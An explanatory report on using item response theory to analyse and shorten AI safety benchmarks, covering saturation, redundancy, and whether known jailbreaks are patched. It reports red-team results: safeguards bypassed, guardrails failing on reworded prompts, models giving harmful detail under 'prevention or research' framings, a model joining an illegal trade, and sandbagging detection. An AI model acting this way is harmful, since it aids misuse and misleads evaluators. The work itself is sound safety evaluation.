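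The function σ turns any number into a probability. If a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, the probability of a safe response is 50%. The discrimination a controls how quickly that probability changes as ability moves away from the difficulty. When a = 2, a model one unit above the difficulty responds safely 88% of the time, and a model one unit below does so 12% of the time. When a = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the item separates the two poorly.

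The scale has no natural zero or unit. Researchers usually fix both by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the numbers only have meaning relative to the models in the study. A prompt that counts as difficult among small models from 2023 may count as easy among this year's, so Spagliardi and colleagues warn against treating a and b as fixed properties of an item.

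### What one response is worth

A response tells you most when it could easily have gone either way. Fisher information measures how much one response narrows the estimate of a model's ability, and under the 2PL it is

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

The table shows how quickly it falls as an item becomes too easy for the model.

| Ability minus difficulty | P(safe) when a = 2 | Information when a = 2 | Information when a = 0.5 |
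|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 0.04 |

With a = 2, an item whose difficulty matches the model's ability gives 1.0 unit of information, and an item three units too easy gives about 0.01. About a hundred of the easy items would therefore give as much information as one matched item. Items three units too hard are just as uninformative, because the formula is symmetrical. The last column shows that an item with low discrimination never gives much information, but the amount falls more slowly as the gap between difficulty and ability grows. An item with high discrimination is useful only for models whose ability is close to its difficulty.

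Information adds across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Ten items with a = 2 and difficulty matched to the model's ability give a standard error of 0.32. Ten items with the same a that are three units too easy give 3.2, about three times the standard deviation of abilities across models, so the tester learns almost nothing about the model's ability.

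Adding up item information assumes that a model's responses are independent once you know its ability. Near-duplicate prompts break this assumption. Two copies of a matched item count as 2.0 units of information, although the second adds hardly any. A large cluster of copies can also distort the ability scale. Because responses to the copies agree, the fit may treat whatever the cluster measures as the ability and give all its items high discrimination. IRT is good at finding items that are too easy, too hard or too weak, but it doesn't detect that two good items are duplicates. It is therefore best to remove repeated text before fitting the response model.

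### How ability differs from the safety score

Once a researcher knows a and b for every item, the most probable ability for a model is the value of θ that satisfies

θ = Σ a(x − P)

where x is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, and the sum covers every item the model took. (A computer finds it by trial and correction, because P also depends on θ.) The responses affect the answer only through the sum of a × x, which is the total discrimination of the items the model passed.

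As a result, when two models take the same items, passing a hard item raises the ability estimate no more than passing an easy item with the same discrimination. But failing an item with a = 2 lowers the estimate more than failing one with a = 0.5. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that evaluators should state what they mean by a capability, points out that two models with the same accuracy can therefore receive different ability estimates.

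The weighting makes statistical sense because a failure on a weakly discriminating item is partly noise, but it makes less sense as a measure of harm because the 2PL has no parameter for how bad a failure is. Discrimination measures how well an item agrees with the other items, so an item on which a model explains how to make a nerve agent may have low discrimination and therefore little weight.

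In practice, ability and safety score rank models almost identically when every model takes the full benchmark. Spagliardi and colleagues found a rank agreement of at least 0.97 between them on all six of their benchmarks. Ability is more useful when models take different items, because a raw percentage on an easy set isn't comparable with one on a hard set.

### Two studies of safety benchmarks

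Most of the evidence on IRT for safety comes from two studies published in the summer of 2026. Spagliardi and colleagues tested whether a short test could rank models in the same order as the full benchmark. They fitted a separate 2PL to each of six benchmarks, using 77 to 82 models for the four that need a judge and 29 for the two multiple-choice ones. Where a judge had graded responses on a scale, they counted only the top grade as safe. To evaluate the short tests, they held out ten models at random, used the rest to fit the 2PL and choose items, and repeated this 70 to 100 times. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, this left 19 calibration models for as many as 11,435 items.

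Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran eight benchmarks with 5,255 items on up to 192 models. They collected one response per item at the least random setting and scored it with the judge that each benchmark prescribes. For their short tests, they held back a quarter of the models and repeated the split 20 times. They used the 134 models with a valid score on every item to examine how the benchmarks relate to one another. They also examined whether the fitted 2PL could help detect deliberate underperformance.

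Only 188 of their items (under 4%) dropped out because they had no valid responses or drew the same result from every model. This is consistent with the claim that many safety items are redundant, because an item can stay in the matrix and still contribute very little. With 192 models, some of them small and old, at least one will fail almost any item, so even an item that 190 models pass is kept.

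The 192 models aren't independent either, since they include 36 versions of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, and 17 OpenAI models. The results for two entries in the catalogue matched each other more closely than either entry's results matched its own second run, so the two were probably the same model under different names. Near-duplicate models shrink the effective sample for the same reason that near-duplicate prompts do. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, dealt with this by choosing 114 models so that no two had results correlating at 0.8 or above.

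Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also left out most of the largest commercial models. For example, they tested only the mini and nano versions from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. An item that separates the models they tested well may be too easy for a flagship model.

### Why small groups of models need priors

Designers of human tests usually want about 500 respondents for a stable 2PL fit, according to *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*. Studies of language models have far fewer test-takers and far more items.

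Suppose that 30 models take an item, and the eight with the highest ability pass while the other 22 fail. A curve with a = 5 fits this pattern better than one with a = 2, and a = 50 fits better still, so the data put no upper limit on the estimate of a. Clean splits like this often occur by luck when the group of models is small. Similarly, the estimated difficulty of an item that nearly every model passes drifts towards minus infinity.

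This matters for shortening a suite because whoever chooses the items will look for high discrimination, and the items with the highest estimates are disproportionately those that chance has made look better than they are. The usual remedy, which both studies used, is a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing any responses. It pulls extreme estimates towards more typical values unless the evidence for them is strong.

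To test how much their sample of models affected the results, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two random halves and fitted the 2PL to each separately. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the second.

| Benchmark | Discrimination kept without priors | Discrimination kept with priors |
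|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

The priors clearly help, but an item that keeps 68% of its discrimination provides only about 46% of its estimated information, because information depends on the square of discrimination. Without priors, the information figure for AdvBench would be about 8%. These results come from fits to halves of at most 96 models. A fit to all 192 should be steadier, and a fit to 19 is probably less steady.

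In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of fitting IRT models on simulated data, where the true values are known. They generated response matrices under 18,000 conditions, using item parameters and abilities from six language-model benchmarks. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve, and both conditions are common in safety data. Spagliardi and colleagues used variational inference, which is one of the four methods and presumably one of the faster ones.

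*HBMIRT* presents a program for fitting response models to small samples and tests it on simulated groups of 50, 100 and 500 people. The simulated items varied in discrimination by only about 20% around their mean. Safety items vary several times as much, so these tests don't establish how well the program would work on safety suites.

The one-parameter, or Rasch, model gives every item the same discrimination, which leaves far fewer numbers to estimate and could make it safer with so few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected it because fitted discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark and a formal test ruled out equal values on all eight. However, BIC, which penalises extra parameters heavily, favoured the simpler model on seven of the eight. They attribute this to the size of the penalty, and they are probably right that discriminations differ. But the BIC result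 also reflects how little data there is per item, and a tester can be confident that items differ without knowing which are best.

They also tried adding a floor to the probability of passing, so that even a very unsafe model sometimes passes. This improved the fit on one benchmark, HarmBench, where they suggest that a lenient judge might create the floor. SafetyBench has a floor because models can guess its multiple-choice answers, but the plain 2PL that Spagliardi and colleagues used assumes that the probability falls to zero. This probably makes some SafetyBench items look less discriminating than they are.

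### Benchmarks where nearly every model passes

Saturation differs greatly between benchmarks. The table gives the counts from Spagliardi and colleagues, along with a measure of how unevenly discrimination is spread.

| Benchmark | Items | Models | Models scoring above 0.95 | Spread of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 77 | 67 | 0.69 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 77 | 19 | 0.61 |
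| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 77 | some | 0.46 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 82 | 0 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 29 | 0 | 0.93 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 29 | 0 | 0.97 |

Scores alone barely distinguish these models on Anthropic Red Team, a set of adversarial dialogues that people wrote in 2022. No model scores above 0.95 on AIR-Bench, partly because the strict scoring counts a response with the judge's second-best grade as unsafe.

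The zero for WMDP has a different meaning because a correct answer there counts as unsafe, so knowledgeable models score badly. A model that knew no biology and guessed among the four options would score about 75%. The absence of high scores is therefore weak evidence about whether models have become safer.

Spagliardi and colleagues argue that IRT can still separate models near the top of the score range. The 67 models scoring above 0.95 on Anthropic Red Team have abilities ranging from 1.19 to 6.06, and two models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 can differ in ability by nearly five units.

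This is less impressive than it sounds, because on 1,000 items those two scores correspond to 43 failures and one failure, which is already a clear difference. The ability scale stretches differences near the top, as does any scale based on odds. Converting the two scores to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), puts them 3.8 units apart without IRT. The stretching also magnifies mistakes, since a model with one failure and a model with three are 1.1 units apart in log-odds, and two errors by the judge could create that whole gap. To separate the safest models reliably, a tester needs more items that those models sometimes fail.

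Saturation and redundancy don't always go together. AIR-Bench has no saturated scores, but a handful of its items can reproduce most of its ranking.

### A few items carry most of the information

The last column of the table gives the coefficient of variation of discrimination, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A value near 0 means the items discriminate about equally well. On WMDP, SafetyBench and AIR-Bench, the coefficient is above 0.9 because most items discriminate weakly and a few very sharply.

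Squaring a amplifies this unevenness. Suppose 90% of a benchmark's items have a = 0.5 and the other 10% have a = 3, which gives a coefficient of variation of 1. If every item's difficulty matches the model's ability, the top tenth supplies 80% of the information. Lowering the top tenth to a = 1.4 reduces the coefficient to 0.46, the value for SimpleSafetyTests, and the top tenth then supplies 47%. Choosing items carefully therefore helps much more on the first benchmark.

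Two of the three highest values come from fits with only 29 models, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The AIR-Bench fit used 82 models and shows a similar spread, which suggests that the pattern isn't just an effect of the small sample. The coefficient is only a rough guide to how far careful selection will beat random selection, and Spagliardi and colleagues found exceptions in both directions.

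An item with low discrimination may be faulty, not just uninformative. Land and Bikel looked for wrong answer keys in 20,986 items from benchmarks where a model picks the better of several responses or the correct option. They excluded items with no clear answer. Of the remaining items, 95 of the 100 with the lowest 2PL discrimination had a wrong key, as did 145 of the lowest 200. GPT-5.4 decided which keys were wrong, with help from other models, so these figures also contain errors. A wrong key lowers discrimination because better models disagree with it more often, so scores on the item no longer rise with ability.

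Safety suites mostly use judges instead of answer keys, but a judge that repeatedly misreads responses to one prompt would have the same effect. The pattern could also come from a real weakness in the best models, such as when only a capable model can decipher a disguised request well enough to answer it. Deleting the item is right if the judge is at fault but a serious mistake if the weakness is real, so someone has to read the responses to tell which it is.

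### Overlap between benchmarks

Fitting a 2PL to each benchmark gives every model one ability score per benchmark, and comparing these scores across benchmarks shows whether they rank models in the same way. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared 134 models on their eight benchmarks. The highest correlation, 0.89, was between ability scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests.

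A correlation of 0.89 means that the two abilities share about 79% of their variance, so running both tests is hard to justify if only a ranking is needed. But predicting a particular model's SORRY-Bench result from its HarmBench result still leaves a typical error of about 46% of the standard deviation between models. The correlation may also be lower among the safest models alone, because a group that ranges from tiny open models to large commercial ones raises the correlation between any two sensible tests.

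Both benchmarks correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, with coefficients between −0.67 and −0.77. Like the harmless half of XSTest, OR-Bench-Hard gives higher scores to models that answer requests that only look harmful. So models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues summarised these correlations using factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that could have produced them. One factor explains 47% of the variance in the table of abilities, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. The researchers chose three factors and named them.

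| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (harmful requests in unusual literary styles), with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC (health questions that call for judgement about when to help) |

Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. Contextual harm and refusal strictness correlated at 0.65.

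### Why a single safety score misleads

If eight benchmarks reduce to two or three factors, much of the suite is redundant. Needing more than one factor is also a reason not to average the suite into one number, because averaging works when benchmarks measure the same thing. Across all eight, the average correlation between pairs was only 0.10, because some pairs were negatively correlated.

Averaging scores across redundant benchmarks gives extra weight to whatever they measure. Suppose model X scores 90% on HarmBench and 40% on OR-Bench-Hard, while model Y scores 60% and 70%. Both average 65%, although X refuses too much and Y refuses too little. If we add SORRY-Bench and each model gets the same score on it as on HarmBench, the averages become 73% for X and 63% for Y. X now appears much safer, even though neither model has changed and SORRY-Bench added almost no information.

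Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score removes the contradiction. The average correlation between the three refusal benchmarks in the comparison then rises from −0.18 to 0.78, and short tests reproduce the combined ranking much better. But the combined score now measures strictness, so a model that refuses everything could rank first. Reporting separate scores for harmful and harmless requests avoids this problem. Whoever shortens the suite needs to decide which scores to report before choosing items, because a short test can accurately reproduce a meaningless average.

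*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) raises a related problem with IRT. The standard formula assumes that success always rises with ability. That suits mathematics but not a tendency such as refusing, because a model can refuse too much as well as too little.

Dropping OR-Bench-Hard because HarmBench partly predicts it would also be a mistake. The negative correlation reflects how developers have trained these 134 models, and the next model may not follow it. A model that learned to refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones would be an improvement, and a tester would see it only by running both benchmarks. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench could diverge too, for instance if a developer trained a model on prompts from one of them.

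### How many factors there are

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge mixed evidence about the model's fit and the number of factors it needs. One standard measure of fit was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three; the conventional threshold is 0.95. A second measure did not reach its usual threshold with any number of factors. A comparison with random data favoured three factors in one version and two in another.

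They also fitted IRT models with several abilities directly to the individual responses. Adding a second ability greatly improved predictions for held-out models, a third improved them about half as much, and a fourth added little. The model with two abilities had the best BIC. They conclude that there are at least two abilities, but that the data don't clearly show whether there are two or three.

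The factor names are even less secure. In a companion post, also called *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the same researchers write that they "eyeballed carefully" to choose the names. Some groupings are hard to explain by content. Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests, falls under truthfulness, and AdvBench, a set of blunt requests with almost no context, falls under contextual harm.

The factors may also reflect how the benchmarks are judged. All four benchmarks in the refusal factor use a language model as the judge. The two in the contextual harm factor search the response for set phrases, such as standard refusals. The two in the truthfulness factor use smaller specialised programs, one a classifier and the other a measure of similarity to reference answers. The three factors therefore match three styles of judging exactly. With only eight benchmarks, this could be a coincidence,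 and the style of judging can't explain why OR-Bench-Hard runs opposite to the others in its group. But scoring may account for part of the separation between the second and third factors. Rescoring all the responses with a single judge would test this.

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) found a different pair of dominant dimensions, safety and general reasoning. It fitted an IRT model with several ability dimensions to the results of 100 open models on 16 benchmarks, ten for safety and six for reasoning. This finding doesn't contradict the result of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who included no reasoning benchmarks, but it shows that the dimensions depend on which benchmarks are included. Ai2 makes the same point about its own analysis.

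Scores on some safety benchmarks are closely related to general reasoning, which a suite made only of safety benchmarks could hide. BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.85 with the reasoning dimension and hardly at all with the safety dimension. A low BBQ score may mean that a model failed to understand the question, so a short test that preserves the BBQ ranking could be ranking models by reasoning ability. WMDP correlated at −0.89 with reasoning, as expected of a test that scores models higher for knowing less. A single benchmark can also measure both dimensions. Most of HarmBench followed the safety dimension, but its requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, leaned towards reasoning.

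## Testing the claim that most known failures are already patched

Suites contain many items that every current model passes, and a common explanation is that developers have already fixed the failures those items once exposed. If that is right, a tester could drop most old prompts and lose very little. The argument has four steps:

1. Researchers publish prompts that make models respond unsafely.
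2. Developers train their next models to respond safely to those prompts.
3. The new models pass nearly all of the published prompts.
4. A large suite of old prompts therefore mostly confirms past repairs.

Developers have made parts of this argument themselves. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the report on testing published with the model, OpenAI wrote that its recent models did almost perfectly on its standard set of requests for forbidden content, and that the set "no longer provides a useful signal" of incremental changes. It planned to publish results on a harder set instead. This claim is narrower than step 4, because a test that can't detect small changes may still detect a large one, and OpenAI didn't claim that the old failures were gone for good.

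### Scores in system cards

There is good evidence that new models pass old tests. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI again reported that its standard test sets had become relatively saturated. It also dropped two older tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads) from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because recent models had saturated them. Anthropic reports similar scores in its system cards, including the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

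| Test | Model | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, known jailbreaks, four categories | gpt-5-thinking | 99.5 to 99.9% |
| OpenAI, known jailbreaks, four categories | gpt-5-main | 93.4 to 97.8% |
| OpenAI, indirect prompt injection | GPT-6 Astra | 99.79% |
| Anthropic, harmful requests, English | Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76% |
| Anthropic, harmful requests, seven languages | Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% |
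| Anthropic, child safety, single requests | Claude Opus 5 | 100% |

The rows aren't comparable. For example, Opus 5 scores lower than the older Opus 4.1, but Anthropic tested Opus 5 in seven languages instead of one. Anthropic also changes the prompts over time, and refreshed a small subset of them for Opus 4.1. It wrote that its multi-turn tests for Claude Opus 4.6, in which a simulated user talks to the model over several messages, are "not intended as static benchmarks".

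The evidence for Google comes from an outside test by Golchin and Wetter, who gave ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, published prompts in their original wording. On average, the models complied with 3.5% of StrongREJECT prompts, just under 4% of AdvBench prompts and 10.6% of HarmBench prompts. The HarmBench figure is about 21 of 200 prompts per model, and developers have had that benchmark since 2024. For these models, the claim that most known failures are patched is fair for AdvBench but somewhat overstates the results on HarmBench.

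The evidence for step 2, that developers train on the published prompts, is indirect. OpenAI describes training Astra on attacks written by other models, which differs from training on public benchmarks. Developers can repair known weaknesses quickly. VentureBeat reports that outside testers got past GPT-5's safeguards in 89% of attempts at first, and in fewer than 1% two weeks later, after patching. This is trade press reporting on security vendors, and it doesn't establish whether OpenAI retrained the model or changed the filters around it.

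### Passing an old prompt doesn't prove a repair

A model can pass an old prompt without anyone having fixed a failure. Claude 2.1 gave safe responses to all 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests in 2023, so when a newer Claude model passes them, it shows that Claude still responds safely to those prompts.

Collecting prompts because an earlier model failed them also makes new models look patched. Suppose two equally safe models are tested on the same 1,000 prompts, and each fails 50, with no relation between their failures. A researcher then publishes the 50 prompts that model A failed. Model B will fail about 5% of these, or two or three prompts, so its developer will seem to have patched 95% of the known failures even though B is no safer than A. Real models share many weaknesses, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it still exaggerates how much has been patched.

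OpenAI's own tests are susceptible to this effect. Its harder replacement set, the Production Benchmarks, uses conversations built around cases that its existing models handled badly. For its fixed set of jailbreaks, OpenAI told attacker models to break earlier GPT models, and it notes that the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected with such a set. Some of Astra's lead over them may therefore come from how OpenAI gathered the prompts.

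To show that a developer has patched a failure, a tester needs results from before and after the patch, on the same prompts and preferably on versions of the same model. New prompts of the same kind also help. If the model improves on the old prompts but not the new ones, the developer has probably fixed the failure only for the old wording.

### What "patched" can mean

A failure may be called patched because the model refuses the exact prompt that researchers published, because it also refuses rewordings of that prompt, or because its developer has removed the underlying weakness, so that the failure doesn't return in another language, in a longer conversation or behind a different pretext. Published prompts test only whether the model refuses their exact wording. Inferring from those refusals that the underlying weakness is gone is the weakest part of the argument.

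The gap can be very large in guardrail models, classifiers that screen requests before a chat model responds. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of these on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, labelled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The margin of error on the new prompts is about eight points, far too small to explain the difference.

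The two sets weren't equally hard, though. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones, and harmless prompts are probably easier to label. This explains little of the gap, because even if Qwen3Guard labeled all 500 correctly, it must also have caught about 85% of the harmful public prompts to reach 91% overall. The wording of the new prompts is a bigger problem. Many presented harmful requests as business or research tasks, so they may have been harder to classify even if they had been familiar.

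Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into the training data. The results are consistent with that but don't establish it. Another classifier, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, had a gap of only 6.5 points, which suggests that the new prompts weren't overwhelmingly harder for every system. (A small gap isn't a recommendation in itself, because a classifier that does badly on both sets will have one too. This one sometimes wrote the harmful content it was supposed to flag.)

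Chat models can also pass a test's published wording and fail elsewhere. Golchin and Wetter found that compliance rises sharply when a request loses its overtly alarming wording. Claude Opus 5's child-safety results show a similar pattern. It scored 100% on single requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 86% of longer conversations without product instructions. Part of this difference comes from the grading, since a conversation has many chances to go wrong and "appropriate" is a stricter standard than "harmless". But Anthropic also reports that the model refused openly abusive requests yet gave too much detail when a user presented the subject as prevention or research.

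A model can also fail a test as published but pass reworded versions of it. Experimenters wrote 200 variants of a scenario published in 2024, in which a model playing a stock trader comes under pressure to use inside information, and ran each variant 100 times per model. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. Llama 3.3 went along with the illegal trade in over 85% of runs on the published text, but in about 1% of runs on much shorter versions.

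This counts against the patching argument, because here the famous prompt is the one that still works. A tester who ran only that prompt would also overestimate how often Llama 3.3 fails in general. The cause is unclear. Variants of about the original length also drew more violations, so the cause could be the length, or the extra pressure in a longer scenario, rather than publication. The result also comes from a single scenario and may not carry over to ordinary harmful requests.

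OpenAI's tests of Astra are the best evidence that a repair can generalise. In each fixed jailbreak test, half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, and Astra refused at high rates. Astra also did better than earlier models against held-out attackers that adapted over several messages, and OpenAI says these attackers differed considerably from those used in training. OpenAI ran these tests on its own model and supplied the attackers. But anyone who claims that a failure is patched should be able to point to a test like this, with attacks that the developer kept out of training.

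### Repairs outside the model

Some failures are patched outside the model. In Anthropic's consumer app, a system prompt (standing instructions added to every conversation) raised Opus 5's score on the long child-safety conversations from 86% to 99%. Anthropic advises developers who build on the model directly to add comparable safeguards if their users may include minors or bad actors. The failure is therefore largely patched in the app but remains in products built on the model without added safeguards.

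Filters can have the same effect. Jin and colleagues tested commercial models and counted explicit refusals separately from queries that the provider's software dropped without a reply. The share of silent drops reached 78.6%, and treating the two differently changed how models ranked on expected harm. Dropping a query protects the user of that service but gives no evidence about how the model would have responded.

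A tester should record which set-up produced each earlier pass, because a pass in a chat app doesn't justify deleting the item from a test of the same model inside an agent.

### Which models have the patches

Whether most known failures are patched depends heavily on the models considered. AdvBench is the clearest example. The ten models that Golchin and Wetter tested complied with few of its prompts. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran it on up to 192 models, from about one billion to about a trillion parameters, and removed any prompt on which the models' responses did not vary. All 520 prompts remained, so each must have drawn at least one response that differed from the rest.

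The same holds for most of their suite, which lost only 188 of its 5,255 items. But this is weak evidence against the patching argument, because one tiny model is enough to keep an item in. A judging error can also keep one in, such as when AdvBench's phrase search counts an unusually worded refusal as compliance. And 42% of the remaining items came from OR-Bench-Hard and TruthfulQA, to which the argument about patched jailbreaks doesn't apply.

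A better measure is how many old prompts still cause failures in models people might choose. Canesse and colleagues ran 15,314 prompts on eight open models, ranging from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to Llama 4 Scout, and kept 6,380 candidate failures, or 5.2% of the responses. Between 5% and 42% of the prompts therefore still caused at least one of the eight models to fail. The low end, about 800 prompts, assumes that all eight models failed on the same prompts, and the high end, 6,380 prompts, assumes that no two models failed on the same prompt. These figures are rough because the automatic classifier that picked out the failures was right on 92.6% of the responses in a human check.

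Five per cent is low enough to support the patching argument for a short ranking test, but it still means thousands of usable failures on models that anyone can download. These models don't get later fixes unless their owners install a new version, and some never will. A team choosing between flagship commercial models can probably drop most blunt old requests, but a team choosing a small model to run on its own computers should try them first.

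Newer models aren't always safer either. Jin and colleagues' study covers 12 models from four families, released over 41 months. Knowledge that could help someone cause harm rose within every family, while defences diverged sharply in strength between providers. No part of the safety profile improved consistently, so a model's release date is a poor substitute for testing it on the old prompts.

### Keeping old prompts as regression tests

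Even a real fix may not last. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) can weaken a model's safety training, and so can developing the next version. Software developers have the same problem with bugs, so when they fix one, they usually write a regression test and run it on every later version to check that the bug hasn't come back.

Young cites research in which fine-tuning weakened safety guardrails when the new training data closely resembled the safety-training data. The most recent measurement of lost robustness comes from *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which compares three Claude models under sustained automated attack. A response counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Opus 4.8 gave 1,315 harmful responses and Fable 5 gave 620. Fable 5.1, a minor update to Fable 5, gave 1,282, although it faced only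 half as many families of attack. On attacks common to all three models, Fable 5 was markedly more robust than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 lost most of that gain.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which change in Fable 5.1 was responsible, or whether it involved fine-tuning. The study also used automated attacks instead of a fixed list of old prompts. But its results undermine the assumption that a new version keeps the previous version's fixes, even for models with extensive safety training.

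Developers have found smaller declines in their own tests. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-main was significantly worse than its predecessor, GPT-4o, in two categories, threatening hate and sexual exploitation. Its reviewers judged the exploitative responses to be low in severity, and the model had improved on requests for illicit advice. The declines appeared on the harder Production Benchmarks, while the differences OpenAI discusses on the saturated standard set were all within noise. An old, easy set may therefore miss a moderate decline, which is one reason to drop it.

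A large enough test can still detect a change in a high score. On Anthropic's harmful requests, Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34% and Opus 4.8 scored 97.46%, which means that unsafe responses rose from 2.54% to 3.66%, or by 44%. The published margins of error are under 0.2 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If Anthropic had used 1,000 independent prompts, the margin of error on the difference between the two models would have been about 1.5 points, too wide to reliably distinguish a 1.1-point drop from chance.

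The way out is to look in the right place. Anthropic traced the drop mainly to two of its 16 policy areas, illegal substances and disordered eating. Suppose that each area has an equal share of the prompts and that the whole drop falls in those two. The unsafe rate there must then have risen by about nine points. A random 1,000-prompt test would contain about 125 prompts from the two areas, which is enough to detect a rise of that size if the tester reports those areas separately. (With 16 areas to check, some will look worse by chance, so a tester should confirm any apparent decline on fresh prompts.)

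It is also possible that nothing broke. Opus 5 refused only 0.09% of harmless requests, compared with 0.35% for Opus 4.8, so Opus 5 may be more willing to answer in general. A regression test detects that behaviour has changed, but someone has to read the responses to decide whether the change is a fault.

Methods that choose items for ranking models will delete good regression tests, so ranking and regression testing need separate lists. The regression list should keep prompts that an earlier version of the same model failed and a later version passed, and the tester should exclude their results from the ranking score. OpenAI did something similar when it tested Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. There is much less reason to include prompts that no version ever failed.

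A test list built from past failures can find only failures that have come back. The three Claude models in the red-team study had different weak points: technical requests for Opus 4.8, requests for information for Fable 5, and persuasion for Fable 5.1. A list built from Opus 4.8's failures could have missed much of what Fable 5.1 got wrong.

One stored prompt per repaired failure is also too few. If a failure returns on only 5% of rewordings, a single prompt has a 5% chance of revealing it, while 59 independent rewordings have a 95% chance. Twenty repaired failures with 60 rewordings each would make 1,200 items. Running them on each version costs about two dollars for chat prompts with a cheap model and judge. For agent tasks, at the median prices of the HAL benchmarks, it would cost about $220 to $3,900, so a team would have to decide which repairs it most needs to keep checking.

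## Choosing one fixed subset for all models

A subset for ranking models should contain the prompts that best distinguish current models, unlike a regression list, which keeps prompts because some model once failed them. The simplest approach is to choose the subset once and give it to every model. A fixed subset runs in the same software as the full suite, and anyone can compare two models prompt by prompt because every model gets the same prompts. However, some prompts will be too easy or too hard for some models.

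Most methods for choosing the subset need a response matrix from calibration models. The tester picks the items that best reproduce those models' results and then checks the choice on held-out models. That check has to include a comparison with a random subset of the same size, because a rank agreement of 0.95 is little improvement if the random subset reaches 0.94.

### How well random choice works

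Suppose two models have safety scores of 60% and 80% on the full suite. On 50 random items, the standard error of the gap between them is about 9 points, so the safer model comes out ahead about 99% of the time. If the scores are 95% and 97%, the safer model comes out ahead only about 70% of the time. (Both figures treat the two models' responses as unrelated. Models tend to fail the same items, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise.)

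A random subset ranks models well when their scores are widely spread and poorly when they bunch together near the top. As the subset grows, its scores approach those of the full suite. But a subset of unusually informative items may measure something slightly different from the suite's average, and adding more such items doesn't necessarily correct this.

### Choosing by Fisher information

The most direct way to use a fitted IRT model is to calculate each item's Fisher information for every calibration model, sum it across those models and keep the items with the highest totals. Spagliardi and colleagues tested this rule and two refinements.

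A small example shows the problem with it. Three calibration models have abilities of −1, 0 and 2, and the tester wants to choose two of the four items below. The figures are rounded.

| Item | Discrimination | Difficulty | Information at −1 | Information at 0 | Information at 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.49 |
| B | 2 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.43 |
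| C | 1.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

A and B have the highest totals, but they are nearly the same item. Together they measure the two weaker models fairly well but give almost no information about the safest one.

The greedy rule fixes this by looking at errors instead of totals. It builds the subset one item at a time, each time adding the item that most reduces

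Σ 1 / √(information so far about the model)

where the sum covers all calibration models. Each term is roughly the standard error of one model's ability estimate, so a model that the test has barely measured contributes a large term.

With only one item, the sum is 6.09 for B, 6.31 for A, 10.87 for C and 12.64 for D. The greedy rule picks B first because B gives slightly more information about the safest model, which has the largest error. The rule then picks C, which lowers the sum to 3.81, compared with 4.37 for A and 5.25 for D.

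A and C would be a slightly better pair, giving 3.71 together, but the rule doesn't change its first choice. It also doesn't check for near-duplicates such as A and B. It left out A only because one model's ability was far from both A and B, and without that model it would pick A and B.

The other refinement adds quotas by difficulty. Spagliardi and colleagues sorted the items into four equal groups by difficulty and used the greedy rule to choose from each group in turn. The quotas make the test cover the full range of difficulty, even when a few items at one level appear far more informative. The drawback is that the test includes some items that almost every model passes or almost every model fails.

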